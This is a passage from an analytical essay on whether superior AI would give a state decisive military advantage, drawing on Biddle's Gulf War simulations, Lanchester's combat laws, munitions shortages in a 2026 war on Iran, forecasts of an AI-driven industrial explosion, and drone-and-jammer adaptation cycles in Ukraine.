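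The result also depends on the simulation's assumptions. When the Army ran its own version, it assumed that the Iraqi tanks would be only partly below ground, and American losses stayed much closer to those in Biddle's runs with one error. Both sides kept to their historical routes in every run. A real commander who met stiff resistance might have stopped and called for artillery or aircraft, although one American officer in the battle told Biddle that he would have followed the same plan.

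Several critics attacked the thesis in the journal *International Security*, and Biddle answered them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). According to Biddle, Daryl Press holds that either skill or technology alone would have been enough to produce the one-sided result. Press's evidence for skill is Burqan, where Marines without the latest weapons beat off an Iraqi attack. His evidence for technology is Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at M1s from close range and, he argues, couldn't penetrate their armour. Biddle replies that defenders such as the Marines at Burqan have often escaped with light losses, whereas the coalition mostly attacked. He adds that the Iraqis at Wadi Al Batin shot poorly, with at least 76 tanks scoring no more than about 11 hits, and still knocked out four M1s by hitting them in the side or rear.

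Biddle's most important reply is that Press is answering a different question. Press explains why the war was one-sided, while Biddle wants to know why losses were ten times lower than in any comparable victory. Biddle leaves open whether the coalition needed both skill and technology for an ordinary one-sided win. His argument is the stronger one on his own question, but Press's question is more useful for AI, because a state with a decisive advantage has to win with acceptable losses, which need not be the lowest ever recorded. Mueller cites a Pentagon limit of about 9,000 American casualties, so the coalition could have done far worse and still have won with losses its leaders had been prepared to accept. It probably could not have sustained the loss of 70% of its vehicles in battle after battle, as the run with an error-free defence would imply.

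Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, who also wrote the comparison of 1940 and 1991, argue that Biddle rests his case on one simulated battle and leaves out air power. They explain the result by friction and "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening. Biddle replies that the simulations fill about eight of his forty pages, and that his theory includes air power as part of technology. He also denies that bombing made the Iraqis incompetent, since they had fought just as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced almost no threat from the air. He finds their theory too vague to test but compatible with his own, since good awareness probably comes from skilled people with the right equipment.

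Biddle later applied the same reasoning to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using 176 interviews with participants from both sides. He concluded that the coalition's low losses may have required Iraqi weaknesses as well as the American speed, precision and awareness that many people credited. One Iraqi battalion had shrunk from 520 soldiers to 150 by the time its commander surrendered, and many units had begun to dissolve before the coalition's advance could have frightened them. His argument covers only the invasion, not the insurgency that followed. The invasion is also a limited second test, because the coalition faced the same army as in 1991, with many of the same faults.

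The part of the thesis that matters most for AI therefore has the least evidence from real wars. Neither campaign shows what happens when an army with a large technological lead attacks a skilled defender. The war in Ukraine includes skilled defenders, but neither side has a technological lead like the coalition's.

### A standard that rises with the attacker

Biddle concludes that, in general, new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less about wars between equally skilled ones. If he is right, a state whose AI designed better weapons could expect huge gains against an unskilled army but modest ones against a skilled army. A rival could protect itself by training, digging in and keeping watch, without matching the weapons. This is the best support in the 1991 evidence for the idea that superior AI has limited value in war.

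The simulations also show a threshold in the weaker side's own capability, which the simple contest formulas lack. Correcting one of the Iraqis' two errors gained them almost nothing, while correcting both transformed the battle. This threshold rises with the attacker's technology. Against attackers without thermal sights, the Iraqis could make one of the two errors and still destroy 39 vehicles, but against attackers with both advantages they had to avoid both errors to change the battle much. If the threshold were fixed, a defender who passed it would have close to enough capability to deny the attacker victory. Because it rises, the defence has to be closer to perfect as the attacker's technology improves, and a sufficiently advanced attacker might require a standard that no human army could meet.

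In his reply to Press, Biddle writes that a hundred years of weapons development would certainly matter and that gross inferiority would be disabling, however skilled the defender. Aschenbrenner expects roughly a century of progress from superintelligence, so he and Biddle disagree less than they seem to. Biddle's evidence undermines the use of 1991 as proof that a lead of 20 or 30 years is decisive by itself, but it is little help in judging a much longer one.

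### If AI supplies the skill

Besides better equipment, AI might supply skills such as planning an attack, keeping units together and noticing an enemy's mistakes. In that case, technology could open a gap between armies with superhuman AI and even the best human armies.

What counts as a mistake depends partly on who is looking for it. An experienced officer would notice tanks behind piles of sand but might miss that two neighbouring battalions change their sentries at the same time, or that there is a small dip in the ground that no gunner can see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-run defence contains 50 such small flaws and that a human attacker has a 2% chance of finding and using each one. There is then a 36% chance that the attacker exploits none of them. If an AI has a 20% chance with each flaw, it will almost certainly exploit at least one, and the defence would have to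 cut its flaws to four or five to get back to about 36%. An army that was nearly error-free by the standards of 1991 might therefore still make mistakes that such an AI could exploit, much as the Americans exploited the Republican Guard's.

AI could also prevent the attacker's own mistakes. In the last run in the table, the Americans kept all their technology and the Iraqis kept both errors, but the American platoons arrived in small groups, three kilometres apart. American losses rose from 2 vehicles to more than 25. A system that kept an inexperienced army's columns together might therefore help it as much as a new generation of tanks would.

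How much of this skill AI can supply is uncertain. Some of it is knowledge and judgment, which software can provide, but much of it is physical work and habit. A program can tell a crew where to dig, but the crew still has to dig, stay awake, maintain its engine and shoot accurately. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if he finds it in time and has a weapon within range, so the invented 20% depends on sensors and weapons as well as on intelligence. Even then, the defender can make the remaining flaws harder to exploit by changing routines at random.

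### Would cheap AI help weak armies more?

The Iraqi mistakes were elementary, so an army would not need superhuman AI to avoid them. An ordinary program could detect from a drone photograph that the army's tanks were visible from three kilometres away. A few cheap sensors could replace the observation posts that failed to report, and a computer could raise the alarm if a sensor stopped transmitting. By Biddle's reasoning, the side that makes the most basic mistakes gains most from such tools. If every army could buy them, the gap in skill between armies would narrow, and quick victories like the one in 1991 would become rarer.

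The simulations suggest that fixing only some of an army's weaknesses may achieve little or nothing. Correcting just one of the two Iraqi errors left American losses at 5 vehicles or fewer, and correcting both helped so much only because the simulated Iraqis met American standards in everything else. A weak army that used AI to dig in and keep watch properly, but still couldn't shoot straight or coordinate its artillery, might do little better than before.

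Lack of knowledge may not be the main problem, either. Iraq had twelve years between the two wars to learn from its defeat, and Biddle had explained the Republican Guard's mistakes in print by 1996, yet its army entered the second war with many of the same weaknesses. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over able ones and discourage realistic exercises, and they might distrust a machine that gave independent advice to every battalion. Unlike a manual or a lessons-learned report, however, AI can check each position every hour and repeat its warnings until somebody fixes the problem.

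A weaker state would also have to work out how good its AI needed to be. A good engine seems to be enough to avoid defeat in correspondence chess, but a good system may not be enough in war. If the system is widely available, the attacker can also buy a copy, practise against it repeatedly and look for mistakes it makes every time.

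## Numbers, munitions and factories

Biddle's simulations varied the skill and technology of the two sides, but not their numbers. In a real war, a side with worse weapons can try to build more of them. Analysts studying how far numbers can replace quality often start from two models that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

### The square law

Suppose that two air forces, A and B, fight until one has no aircraft left. Every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, and it switches to a new target as soon as it has shot one down. Each side's losses per minute then depend on how many enemies are firing at it:

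dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

A and B are the numbers of aircraft still flying, α is the number of enemies that each of A's aircraft shoots down per minute, and β is the same for B's. Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes their right-hand sides equal, so αA² and βB² always fall at the same rate. The difference between them stays constant, so the side that starts with the larger value will still have aircraft when the other has none.

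Under the square law, a force's fighting strength equals the quality of its weapons times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more aircraft.

ScienceBlog reports an example from the RAND study of AI and future warfare. One air force has 300 highly capable autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 simpler drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500. The drones win, with about 304 left. (ScienceBlog describes each fighter as killing nine enemies for every one it loses. That would be true if the sides had equal numbers, but here 300 fighters shoot down only 646 drones, or about two each.)

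The same formula shows what happens if AI makes the fighters better or worse.

| Quality of a fighter relative to a drone | Winner | Aircraft the winner has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drones | 901 |
| 5 | Drones | 673 |
| 9 (RAND's example) | Drones | 304 |
| 10 | Drones | 50 |
| 11 | Fighters | 89 |
| 20 | Fighters | 212 |
| 100 | Fighters | 285 |

The fighters win this battle once they are slightly more than 10 times as good as the drones. Improving them from 10 times to 11 times the drones' quality turns a defeat into a victory. Improving them from 20 times to 100 times saves another 73 aircraft, and no improvement after that could save more than 15. An air force whose fighters were 9 times as good as the drones would therefore be right to spend heavily on AI that made them 12% better, while one already at 20 times would gain much less from a fivefold improvement.

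No number of drones makes their side permanently safe, because the number needed keeps rising as the enemy's fighters improve, though much more slowly than the fighters' quality. The drone side needs more than 900 aircraft to beat 300 fighters that are nine times as good, 3,000 if the fighters are 100 times as good, and about 9,500 if they are 1,000 times as good.

The RAND team's historical case is the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. The team puts its lethality advantage over the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang at roughly 9 to 1. Under the square law, three Mustangs per jet would have cancelled that advantage. Germany also lacked the fuel and trained pilots to get most of its jets into combat. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND analysts suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage any side can get against a sophisticated opponent.

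One aircraft is weak evidence for such a general ceiling. The two types came from the same war, while Aschenbrenner is thinking of weapons from several decades ahead. A biplane from 1918 could hardly have caught or shot down an Me 262. In the equations, β would then be close to zero, and no realistic number of biplanes would have been enough. Greater numbers reliably offset better AI only if the weaker side's weapons can still hit the leader's.

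### When the better aircraft win

Lanchester's other model, the linear law, suits fights in which the larger force cannot use all its weapons at once, such as a series of duels. Strength then equals quality times numbers. The 300 fighters have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, so the fighters win, with a loss of about 106 aircraft. They would win with any quality ratio above 3.2.

RAND's result therefore depends on all 950 drones being able to join the fight. They would have to reach the same airspace at the same time and avoid wasting shots on the same targets. Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, examined a mesh of cheap drones that would work as a closed system, without outside links that an enemy could disrupt. Such a mesh might bring a swarm closer to the square law.

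A good planner on the fighters' side would try to split the swarm. If the 300 fighters could meet the drones in two groups of 475, they would beat both, with about 255 fighters left after the first and about 200 after the second. Better decisions can make up for a shortage of aircraft, even if the fighters themselves are no better. But the drones' commander can also use AI to keep them together, and the fighters' side would then need better hardware or more of it.

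### How AI changes the price of numbers

The RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the same money, a side could therefore buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters. To win against them, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good (4.7 squared) under the square law, but only 4.7 times as good under the linear law.

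The side with cheaper aircraft would need slightly more than three times as many to overcome a quality disadvantage of 9 to 1, and would spend around 64% as much as its enemy. In the past, according to ScienceBlog, the side that relied on mass had to spend more overall. Robotic aircraft are cheaper because they need no cockpit, ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years like missiles.

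None of this requires superhuman AI. A drone needs enough AI to fly, recognise a target and stay with its swarm, and beyond that a better program may add less than another hundred drones. So a state with weaker AI but more factories could gain more from this change than the leader in AI. The purchase price is only part of the cost, though. A drone without the range to reach the battle adds nothing to its side's numbers, and more range makes a drone more expensive.

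Armies also have to be willing to buy cheap weapons and lose them. According to ScienceBlog's summary, the Pentagon should avoid loading every robot with expensive features. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that the Pentagon will have to keep changing its culture to become more agile and innovative.

### The bottleneck rule

Lanchester's equations leave out ammunition, which real forces use up. An air force cannot strike more targets than it has found, or more than it has munitions for:

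targets struck ≤ the smaller of (targets found) and (munitions available ÷ munitions needed per target)

Whichever is scarcer, identified targets or munitions, limits the number of strikes. If an air force finds 200 targets a day and has munitions for 100, an AI that finds 400 a day does not increase the number of strikes. Faster planning would only use up the stock sooner.

AI can still improve the choice of targets. Suppose that 80 of the 400 targets really matter. An air force that picks 100 at random hits 20 of those 80 on average, while one that ranks them perfectly hits all 80, and better ranking can't add to that. AI can also reduce the number of munitions each target takes. If each target takes one bomb instead of two, the same stock destroys twice as many targets, but most targets will always need at least one.

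Weisiger expects the rate of resupply to limit even an army that uses AGI well, because capable opponents would fire so heavily on each other that no system would reliably survive for long.

If a state builds 100 drones a day and each lasts five days, it keeps 500 in the field. A rival that builds 300 a day keeps 1,500, provided they last as long. By a rough calculation using the square law, the smaller producer needs drones that are nine times as effective or that survive three times as long. If AI can make drones last longer at all, that is therefore a better use of it than improving their aim by the same factor.

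Missile defence is also limited by how many missiles the defender can shoot down at once. The article *Drones and the changing character of war* applies Lanchester's laws and the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, to drone warfare. In a salvo model, missiles arrive together, and those the defender can't shoot down hit their targets. If the defender can stop 40, a salvo of 50 scores 10 hits and a salvo of 100 scores 60, so doubling the attack multiplies the hits by six. The defender still needs interceptors for the next salvo.

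### The war on Iran

The 2026 war on Iran partly tests these ideas, because American forces used AI to help choose targets and then ran short of some munitions. The United States and Israel began strikes in February. According to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), a ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. The memorandum soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran has tried to blockade the strait and has reported that several ships hit mines there. The United States has blockaded Iran's ports and helped tankers pass through the strait.

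On 30 November, Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) described the ceasefire as fragile. The next day, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, President Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade.

Foreign Policy's figure of more than 13,000 targets suggests that American forces could find and strike targets in great numbers, although accounts differ on whether such totals include Israeli strikes. The results look poorer judged by what the United States wanted afterwards. By December it had no lasting settlement, and Iran could still threaten shipping in the strait. This outcome alone does not show that production was the limit, because bombing may fail to bring political success for reasons unrelated to munitions.

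### What ran short

Most of the published figures on American munitions stocks come from CSIS or unnamed officials, and news sites repeat them at second or third hand. The table combines figures from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*, CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* and Soha's *Mỹ 'đốt' số tên lửa tương đương 19 năm mua sắm*, a Vietnamese report. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down ballistic missiles, and Tomahawks are long-range cruise missiles that strike land targets.

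| Weapon | Stock before the war (CSIS) | Used in the war | Output per year | Planned output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, newest types | 2,200–2,330 | 1,050–1,500 (CSIS); about half (CNN) | 600–650 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 452 | Up to 48% (CSIS); nearly 80% (CNN) | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | – | More than 1,000 (CSIS) | About 60 | More than 1,000 |

The range for Patriots partly reflects different CSIS estimates, with maximums of 61% and 67% of the stock. The disagreement over THAAD is more serious. At least 235 interceptors remained if CSIS is right, but only about 90 if CNN's sources are. Gulf News cites a Reuters report that the military had used "virtually all" of its long-range precision missiles. This may refer mainly to ATACMS, the ballistic missiles the US Army fires from trucks.

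The title of Soha's article refers to missiles worth 19 years of purchases, a figure that is easy to misread. It does not fit Patriot, because the US military bought about 225 a year before the war and used five to seven years' worth. It is close for Tomahawk, since 1,000 missiles at 60 a year is nearly 17 years' worth. But the 60 is uncertain, because Gulf News also reports that the Pentagon receives about 15 Tomahawks a month, or 180 a year.

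The Pentagon receives about 20 Patriots a month, so it would need four to six years to replace the ones it fired. It could do so in roughly two years if it took all of the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's current output, but other countries are waiting for the same missiles. CSIS expects restocking Patriots, THAADs and Tomahawks to take at least three years. A new order takes an average of three and a half years to complete for Patriots and nearly four and a half for THAADs. Solid rocket motors are the tightest constraint, according to Gulf News.

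The government has given conflicting accounts of how low American munitions stocks are. Trump claimed that they were "virtually unlimited" and, according to *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (Scribner, 2026), reacted angrily to reports of a shortage. But an official described key stocks as "extremely low" (ABC News, *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026), and AP (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing manufacturers to speed up production and refill a diminished stockpile. Experts said in *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) that neither cheap munitions nor new contracts would solve the problem immediately.

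Both sides of this dispute are partly right, because the shortage affected only some weapons. Officials told CBS News that the United States still had plenty of guided bombs. CSIS thinks the country has enough munitions for any plausible turn in the war on Iran, but worries more about a conflict with China, in which missile defence would matter a great deal.

The bottleneck rule therefore applies to each kind of munition separately. American forces ran low on long-range weapons and on interceptors to stop Iran's missiles, but the available evidence doesn't show that they found more targets in Iran than they had bombs for. An air force can replace some Tomahawks with bombs once its aircraft can fly safely over the target, but CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles.

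Better AI might make a supply of interceptors last longer. If a crew normally fires two at each incoming missile, and a more accurate system allows it to fire one, the same stock lasts twice as long. An AI that could predict which missiles would land in empty desert would save more. But any missile heading for a city still needs an interceptor, and a patient enemy can keep firing until the interceptors run out.

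### Would superhuman AI have run out too?

This war may be a poor guide to superhuman AI. Nobody knows how it would have gone without the AI tools, which helped staffs with work that people also do. The tools did not design missiles or run factories. The two sides were also very unequal, and the United States was free to stop bombing when it liked.

The shortage also began before the war. According to CBS News, General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, warned in December 2025 that stocks of missile-defence munitions would stay critically low until 2030. Officials blamed transfers to Ukraine, the defence of Israel and a shrunken defence industry. Despite the general's warning, the stockpile was not filled in time. A superhuman AI might have given the same warning ten years earlier, when it would have been cheaper to act on, but this would have helped only if somebody had ordered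 more missiles.

AI depends on factories and power stations of its own, which an enemy can also attack. In November 2026 Iran threatened to strike data centres that American companies are developing in the region if the United States resumed the war, according to Gulf News. A state whose weapons relied on a few data centres would have to use interceptors to defend them.

### Could AI multiply production itself?

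All these limits depend on the factories that already exist. If AI can build and run new ones, the limits on production may be temporary. Forethought, a research organisation, has worked out this argument in the most detail and calls the result an industrial explosion. Its paper *The industrial explosion* says this would follow an explosion in AI capability, would be slower at first, and would have three stages.

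In the first stage, AI directs human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that workers could become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that the number of manual workers could double, presumably because people who had lost office jobs would take factory ones. These gains multiply to a factor of 12, which the piece rounds to 10 and predicts within a few years.

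In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. *The industrial explosion* argues that with today's physical technology and full automation of mental work, the robots could copy themselves about once a year. In the third stage, extremely small machines would build things close to the limits of physics, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure for the second stage by a different method. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. This gives Forethought's estimate some support, but both estimates assume that AI can automate physical work completely, and there is no data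 yet from an economy where this has happened.

Weapons production can grow quickly when a government makes it a priority. American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every 16 or 17 months without AI. They did it by taking workers and materials from civilian industry, so the whole economy grew much more slowly than aircraft output. A tenfold rise in missile production would likewise be much easier than a tenfold rise in all production.

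The military consequences would be large well before the third stage. Suppose a leader's output of robots and weapons doubles every year and its rival's every three years, from an equal start. After three years the leader produces four times as much as its rival, and after six, 16 times as much. If the forces in the field grow in the same proportion and their weapons are equally good, the square law gives the leader 16 times its rival's strength after three years and 256 times after six. The rival could not make up for that by buying cheaper drones, because the leader would have more of those too.

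### Energy, parts and time

Robot production is still growing far more slowly than Forethought's second stage requires. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, production doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot, and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most components are not a constraint. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that slows a motor down. Reducer supply limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times present output. Even if production doubled every year, it would take nearly five years to reach that limit, and Epoch AI expects the supply to increase by then.

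Energy is a more basic limit. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *The industrial explosion* objects that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels could not double as fast as the piece implies, because of the energy needed to build each copy. Suppose a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it. A factory that put all its power into making panels could then double its supply in about eight months. If the rest of the factory took as much energy to build as the panels did, doubling would take 17 months. Doubling every week would require the whole factory to generate, in about ten days, all the energy used to build it. Ordinary solar panels could not do that, though other power sources might.

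Materials may run short before the number of robots can double in under a week. *The industrial explosion* forecasts that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Starting from one doubling a year, the growth rate has to double six times to reach that speed, so the number of robots would have to double between 6 and 30 times first.

| Doublings of robots before their growth rate doubles | Time until robots double in under a week | Growth in the number of robots by then |
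|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64 times |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 10 years | A billion times |

Growth by a factor of 64 seems physically possible. Growth by a factor of a billion probably does not. Factories now build only about 17,000 humanoid robots a year, but a billion times that would be about 2,000 a year for every person on Earth. In the slower cases, energy and materials would therefore stop the acceleration before doubling times fell to a week. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also discusses production bottlenecks as one of nine counterarguments to the idea that automation could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

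However, a leader doesn't need weekly doubling to overwhelm a rival. Three or four yearly doublings might be enough, and no law of physics obviously rules those out. The weaker side's best hope is that the doublings take several years, which gives it time to build its own forces or hide missiles where the leader cannot find them. If war began in the first months of the expansion, both armies would fight mostly with what they already had.

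The state with the best AI may also not have the fastest-growing industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building factories, whether such a government could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If a follower starts three years late and both countries double their output every year, the follower stays at an eighth of the leader's output while both keep growing at that rate. It catches up only if the leader reaches a limit on energy or materials first and hasn't interfered with the follower's growth before then.

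## Adaptation: how long an advantage lasts

A country that cannot match its rival's factories may still be able to make the rival's weapons less effective. It can respond to a new weapon by countering it (for example, by jamming a drone's radio link), copying it, or avoiding the kind of fight in which it excels. Soldiers in Ukraine do the last of these when they move in twos and threes so that no group is worth much as a target. The weapon's owner then changes it or invents another, and the cycle starts again.

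*Drones and the changing character of war* explains drone warfare partly by the Red Queen effect, the idea from evolutionary biology that competing species have to keep evolving just to hold their position. The effect is named after the queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who runs as fast as she can to stay in the same place. But a side that adapts much faster than its opponent may still pull ahead.

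### Counting uncountered innovations

A simple formula shows how far ahead:

average number of uncountered innovations = innovations per week × weeks that each one lasts

According to Little's law, the average number of uncountered innovations an army has equals the number it fields per week multiplied by the weeks the enemy takes to counter each one. If an army fields one innovation every 12 weeks and the enemy takes 6 weeks to counter it, the average is 0.5. If AI lets the army field one every 2 weeks, the average rises to 3. If the enemy then learns to counter each innovation in 3 weeks, the average falls to 1.5. This is still three times the original average, although each advantage lasts half as long.

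| The army fields an innovation every | Enemy needs 12 weeks to counter it | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Day | 84 | 42 | 21 | 7 |

An army that innovates six times faster keeps its gain unless the enemy also counters six times faster. Adaptation therefore wears down each advantage but doesn't limit how many the faster innovator can have at once. It does give the slower side some relief, because the faster side sometimes has no working innovation. If innovations arrive at random, an army that averages 0.5 working innovations at a time has none 61% of the time, while an army that averages 3 has none only 5% of the time.

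The war in Ukraine shows that some innovations are more valuable than others and that a countered innovation can still be useful. The model treats all innovations as equally valuable and countered ones as worthless.

### Guided shells under jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS. The Japan Times (2024) reports that two confidential Ukrainian studies found that Excalibur and a ground-launched guided bomb both worked well when they arrived but lost their effectiveness as Russian forces adapted. Ukraine stopped using them, according to two artillery commanders.

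Accounts differ on how long this took. Patt's March 2024 testimony to Congress, *Too Critical to Fail*, puts Excalibur's hit rate at 70% at first and 6% after six weeks. Kyiv Post reports a slower decline, from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, based on nearly 3,000 shells. It gives more detail about the source of its figures, though the data for the later months were incomplete. In both accounts the shell still hit some targets, but gunners needed about 17 shells per hit at 6%, compared with about two at 55%, which is poor value for an expensive shell.

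Jamming also made American HIMARS rockets much less accurate, and leaked US documents cited in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* suggest that it did the same to some guided bombs. The US Air Force had wanted those bombs because low cloud spoiled many laser-guided strikes in the 1991 Gulf War. GPS guidance works through cloud but depends on a weak radio signal. Because several weapons relied on that signal, Russia could make them all less effective with one kind of countermeasure. A side that fields many innovations may therefore have fewer independent advantages than the model implies.

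### Four years of drones and jammers

The drone war is a longer test. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces it through interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers.

| Period | Drones | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Ukrainians use commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8–10 km away | Large jammers on trucks |
| Autumn 2022 | Signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries extend the range to 10.5 km | Jammers still mounted on trucks |
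| 2023 | Pilots steer explosive drones into targets by watching an onboard camera | Jammers of 1–30 kg that soldiers and vehicles can carry, tuned to the drones' own frequencies |
| 2024 | Pilots steer drones through 5–15 km of fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect | Guns, nets and other barriers, and interceptor drones |
| 2025 | AI recognises the target and guides the drone to it | More interceptors, with AI to direct them |

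The last step had begun earlier, in workshops. In 2024 Scharre watched a Ukrainian developer demonstrate a drone that locked onto a patch of pixels and flew into the target after the pilot had let go of the controls. It used no sophisticated machine learning, and Scharre describes the developer as essentially "a guy in his garage". Such a drone needs no radio link on its final approach, when jamming is usually strongest. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that one such model, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

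Most observers estimate that a full cycle takes weeks to months. Patt told Congress that the Ukrainians had to reprogram or replace a radio after about three months, and that a new weapon was most effective for about two weeks. In summer 2025 Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst at the research organisation CNA, estimated that both sides developed new drones and defences every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes of cycles lasting months, weeks and sometimes days. These are experts' impressions, and nobody seems to have published a count.

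Estimates of how long an advantage lasts mix small changes with large ones. A new radio frequency may give an advantage for three weeks, but fibre-optic drones spread in 2024, and by the end of 2025 armies could still only shoot them down or block their way. A few long-lived innovations can matter more than many short-lived ones. If nine out of ten changes last 3 weeks each and the other lasts 100 weeks, the average is almost 13 weeks, and the longest-lasting change accounts for nearly 80% of the total. A superhuman AI might therefore gain more by finding ideas that are hard to counter than by producing ideas faster.

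How much an advantage achieves while it lasts also matters. In October 2025 Russian commanders began sending armoured vehicles forward under thick fog, because most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras. In early November a column advancing this way broke through near Pokrovsk and hastened the collapse of the city's defences. The Ukrainians then fitted many drones with thermal cameras, which see through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the year. CEPA credits the cameras, though other things may also have slowed the Russians. The tactic worked for perhaps two months, but the cameras came too late to help the defenders of Pokrovsk.

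### Has the war been revolutionary?

Biddle, who attributed the 1991 result to skill and technology together, thinks that adaptation has cancelled most of the effect of new technology in Ukraine. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he compares tank losses there with those in the world wars. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in the first year and a half. Germany lost 113% of its initial stock in 1943 alone, and Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, but few people at the time concluded that the tank was obsolete.

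Biddle makes a similar argument about artillery. It inflicted about two casualties per hundred shells in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine, where drones helped to find the targets. He sees this as a steady rise of about 0.05 casualties per hundred shells each year. The Ukraine figure assumes that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties and relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of those casualties. If the ministry overstated Russian losses, the real figure is lower and Biddle's case is stronger.

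Biddle wrote in August 2023, before the largest growth in drone use. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70% by 2025. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gives a similar figure and argues that the war does amount to a revolution, which he defines as established ways of fighting ceasing to produce the expected results. Control of the air at high altitude no longer protects troops from drones flying at treetop height, and large formations suffer heavy losses before they meet the enemy. In the introduction to *War and the Modern Battlefield* (Jones and Daniels, 2025), the historian Eliot Cohen also writes that "the pure evolutionary model no longer suffices", although he thinks the truth usually lies between evolution and revolution.

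The drone figures call for some caution. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* notes that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always competing for resources. It adds that defences against drones are improving fast, so drones may never again dominate as they did in 2022 and 2023.

Biddle and Zagorodnyuk disagree partly because Biddle looks at losses, while Zagorodnyuk looks at what armies gave up to keep losses down. Attacking on foot saved Russian armoured vehicles but made it harder to exploit a breakthrough. When attackers leave their vehicles behind, low tank losses may be a sign of how dangerous drones are to tanks. Biddle is right that armies adapted, but adapting also limited what they could do, and it limited attackers more than defenders. Zagorodnyuk thinks the new weapons favour defence for now, though perhaps not permanently.

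### Copying

Ukraine experimented with fibre-optic drones from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. Russia saw the technology and began mass-producing its own versions in November 2024. These normally fly 10 to 25 kilometres, and reportedly up to 65. So a rival with better factories may copy a weapon and get more out of it than its inventor does.

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex, and therefore so hard to copy, that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China has struggled to match American fighter aircraft. In War on the Rocks, they write that this is partly because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through practice and never write it down. They cite Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary,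 and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge is hard to steal if it cannot be written down.

This argument may not apply well to AI. Scharre thinks that algorithms are hard to contain because researchers publish so much. A trained model is also a file, so a spy who copies it gets whatever know-how it has absorbed, including skills that no engineer could put into words. The thief would still need enough computers to run it, and those are much harder to smuggle than a file. Russia's Lancet attack drones contain smuggled Nvidia computing modules, according to Ruzic, but a data centre needs far more hardware than a few small modules.

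A rival that cannot steal the leader's AI can build its own and follow some months behind. Even if that lag stays constant, the rival can fall further behind in weapons if the leader innovates faster. By Little's law, the number of innovations the rival lacks equals the rate at which the leader fields them multiplied by the lag. If the leader fields one every 2 weeks and the rival copies each after 26 weeks, the rival always lacks 13. If the leader speeds up to one a day and the lag stays the same, the rival lacks 182.

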